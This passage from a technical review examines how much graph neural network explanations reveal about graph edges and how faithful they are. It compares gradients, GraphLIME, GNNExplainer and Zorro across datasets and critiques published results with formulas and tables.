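Olatunji and colleagues conclude that gradients are the least faithful explanations and reveal the most about the graph, although GraphLIME is just as unfaithful in their own results. On Cora, the methods cover every combination of high and low fidelity and edge information. Zorro is high on both, GraphLIME is low on both, GNNExplainer is high only on fidelity, and Grad is high only on edge information.

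The entropies help explain why two of the explainers score near chance. GNNExplainer's masks are almost uniform on Cora, and also on CoraML and Bitcoin, where the maximum entropies are 5.70 and 2.08. These masks preserve predictions because they keep part of every feature, and they look alike whether or not two nodes are linked. GraphLIME has the opposite problem. Its entropy on Cora is equivalent to an even spread over between two and three words, so most pairs of explanations probably share no words and tie at a similarity of 0.

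The low fidelity of gradients is weaker evidence than it looks, because RDT-Fidelity gives raw gradients lower scores for their small scale, as it did in the BAGEL results.

The edge information in gradients is harder to dismiss. Part of it comes from the predicted class. In a linear GCN, the gradients of all nodes with the same predicted class point in the same direction, and linked papers mostly share a class. If explanations revealed only the class, and every prediction were correct, the AUROC would be about

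$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(h - h_{\text{random}}),$$

where $h_{\text{random}}$ is the chance that two random nodes share a class. For Cora this gives about 0.82, well short of the 0.98 that Grad reached.

The rest may come from message passing itself. In a two-layer GCN with ReLUs, the gradient of node $i$'s logit for class $c$ with respect to its own features is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{u \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{d_i d_u}\; w_c\, D_u\, W_1$$

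Here $W_1$ holds the first layer's weights, $w_c$ holds the second layer's weights for class $c$, and $D_u$ records which hidden units are active at node $u$. If $i$ and $j$ are linked, both gradients contain $D_i$ and $D_j$, plus a term for every neighbour that $i$ and $j$ share. The gradient depends on the edges because the model's computation does, so it can rank features well and still contain information about the edges.

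A test of a privacy defence shows that explanations can lose information about edges but keep most of their fidelity. Olatunji and colleagues randomly flipped entries of Zorro's masks for Cora. At the strongest setting, the masks lost about a quarter of their original words and grew to the equivalent of about 370 words. The AUROC for recovering edges fell from 0.87 to 0.56, but RDT-Fidelity fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Much of the remaining fidelity probably came from the added words, since a larger mask leaves less of the input to replace with noise.

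### Explanations with added noise

In 2026, Sahoo and colleagues tested how well a graph's edges can be predicted from explanations after adding random noise to them. They used differential privacy, which calibrates the noise to limit what an output reveals about any one record. Lower values of the parameter $\varepsilon$ mean more noise, and the results below are for $\varepsilon = 5$. The graph neural networks had three layers. A separate trained model predicted edges from the noisy explanations and was scored by average precision, which is high if true edges rank above unlinked pairs. Chance is about 0.5.

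| Dataset | Backbone | Label-fidelity: Grad | Label-fidelity: GNNExplainer | Edge recovery: Grad | Edge recovery: GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 0.336 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.860 |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 0.187 | 0.947 | 0.669 | 0.771 |
| IMDB | GCN | 0.325 | 0.974 | 0.803 | 0.515 |
| IMDB | GraphSAGE | 0.347 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| Amazon-ratings | GCN | 0.798 | 0.885 | 0.581 | 0.524 |
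| Amazon-ratings | GraphSAGE | 0.770 | 0.999 | 0.630 | 0.615 |

With the GCN, GNNExplainer had the higher label-fidelity on all three graphs but the better edge recovery only on Cora. On IMDB, its explanations preserved 97% of the correct classes but revealed almost nothing about the edges. The researchers conclude that label-fidelity tracks edge-fidelity on homophilic graphs but not on heterophilic ones. They also claim that GNNExplainer and GraphLIME reveal more about the edges than gradients do on every homophilic graph, and that gradients reveal more under strong heterophily.

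Their full results support only part of this claim. The next table gives the AUROC for edge recovery on five of the seven graphs. Standard deviations over five runs were between 0.02 and 0.04.

| Dataset | GCN: Grad | GCN: GraphLIME | GCN: GNNExplainer | GraphSAGE: Grad | GraphSAGE: GraphLIME | GraphSAGE: GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.736 | 0.717 | 0.836 | 0.670 | 0.705 | 0.774 |
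| CiteSeer | 0.801 | 0.665 | 0.897 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.685 |
| PubMed | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.710 |
| IMDB | 0.819 | 0.472 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.732 | 0.751 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.570 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.592 | 0.601 |

GraphLIME does worse than Grad on all three citation graphs with the GCN, and the gap is clear on CiteSeer. It does better than Grad with GraphSAGE, but the margins are about as large as the variation between runs. Grad beats both GraphLIME and GNNExplainer with the GCN on ogbn-arxiv, which the paper groups with the homophilic graphs.

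The reversal on heterophilic graphs also depends on the backbone. With GraphSAGE, Grad and GNNExplainer were practically tied on IMDB and close on Amazon-ratings. On Chameleon, Grad led with the GCN (0.648 to 0.586), but GNNExplainer led with GraphSAGE (0.800 to 0.741). Homophily alone can't explain this pattern, because the graph is the same in both cases.

*ReconXF* (Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports the opposite result for GraphLIME. It added noise to the features and labels but not to the explanations. The best AUROC with Grad was 0.96 on Cora, 0.98 on CiteSeer and 0.76 on PubMed, compared with 0.56, 0.65 and 0.66 with GraphLIME. The paper describes GraphLIME as fitting a linear model to altered inputs, which is closer to LIME, so its implementation may differ from the original. The 2026 advice to prefer gradients for privacy on homophilic graphs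 is therefore risky, and clearly wrong for explanations released without noise.

The theory behind that advice assumes that a gradient explanation depends only on the node's own features, while GraphLIME and GNNExplainer average over a neighbourhood and so resist noise better. The formula above shows that the assumption about gradients fails for a GCN with two or more layers. The noise may also affect the ranking of explainers, because noise that is not scaled to each explainer can swamp small gradients but barely change a mask with values near 0.5.

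### Whether edge recovery measures edge-fidelity

Sahoo and colleagues say that edge recovery follows edge-fidelity, but they do not tabulate edge-fidelity. The nearest substitute in their results is the AUROC for direct similarity of the noisy explanations, which stayed between 0.465 and 0.547 for every explainer and graph, even where the trained model recovered edges well. That model must have used something other than pairwise similarity, perhaps including patterns it learned in the graph's edges during training.

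Their account of IMDB also conflicts with their definition. They attribute Grad's success there to linked nodes having opposing explanations. If so, the explanations of linked nodes would be less alike than those of unlinked nodes, and edge-fidelity would be low, as in the dating network, despite high edge recovery.

A control experiment suggests that much of the edge information in the explanations comes from the node features themselves. The researchers repeated the measurement with noisy node features in place of explanations. On IMDB, the GCN version of this control had an average precision of 0.802, against 0.803 for Grad. On Cora, it reached 0.850, against 0.860 for GNNExplainer. In these cases, the explanations revealed about as much about the edges as the features did without an explainer. A better test of whether explanations reflect the edges a model uses would compare explanations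 of a GNN with those of a network trained on the same features but without edges. Any extra edge information in the GNN's explanations would have to come from its use of the graph.

### High label-fidelity on a heterophilic graph

GNNExplainer had a label-fidelity of 0.974 on IMDB, while explainers in the GraphXAI benchmark were less faithful on a heterophilic graph. Both results can be correct because the experiments measured different things.

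The IMDB figure is for feature masks, while the GraphXAI comparison covers explanations of graph structure. Agarwal and colleagues also scored feature masks, and even the best explainer was barely better than random.

The measures also respond to different changes. Suppose masking lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-class task. Under label-fidelity, this is a complete success because the predicted class is still correct. GraphXAI's unfaithfulness score is 0.46 because it measures the change in the probabilities. The size of the explanation also matters, since nearly any mask would preserve the class if $k$ were large enough. Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25%. Sahoo and colleagues do not state their $k$ or give a random baseline.

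The graphs also differ. GraphXAI's generator gave linked nodes dissimilar features and left the labels unchanged, whereas IMDB's low $h$ refers to its labels. The models had 16 hidden units per layer in GraphXAI and 256 in the IMDB experiment.

Node features can strongly affect label-fidelity. Plain gradients (Grad) scored 0.187 on Cora with GraphSAGE and 0.770 on Amazon-ratings. On Cora, the words with the largest gradients may mostly be absent ones, so keeping only those would leave the model with an almost empty input. Amazon-ratings describes its products with averaged word vectors, which have few zeros. This difference could produce the gap in scores even if the two graphs were equally homophilic. GNNExplainer's high label-fidelity on IMDB could reflect a good choice of features or an easy test. Scoring its masks and random feature masks of the same size with GraphXAI's measure would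 help distinguish the two explanations.
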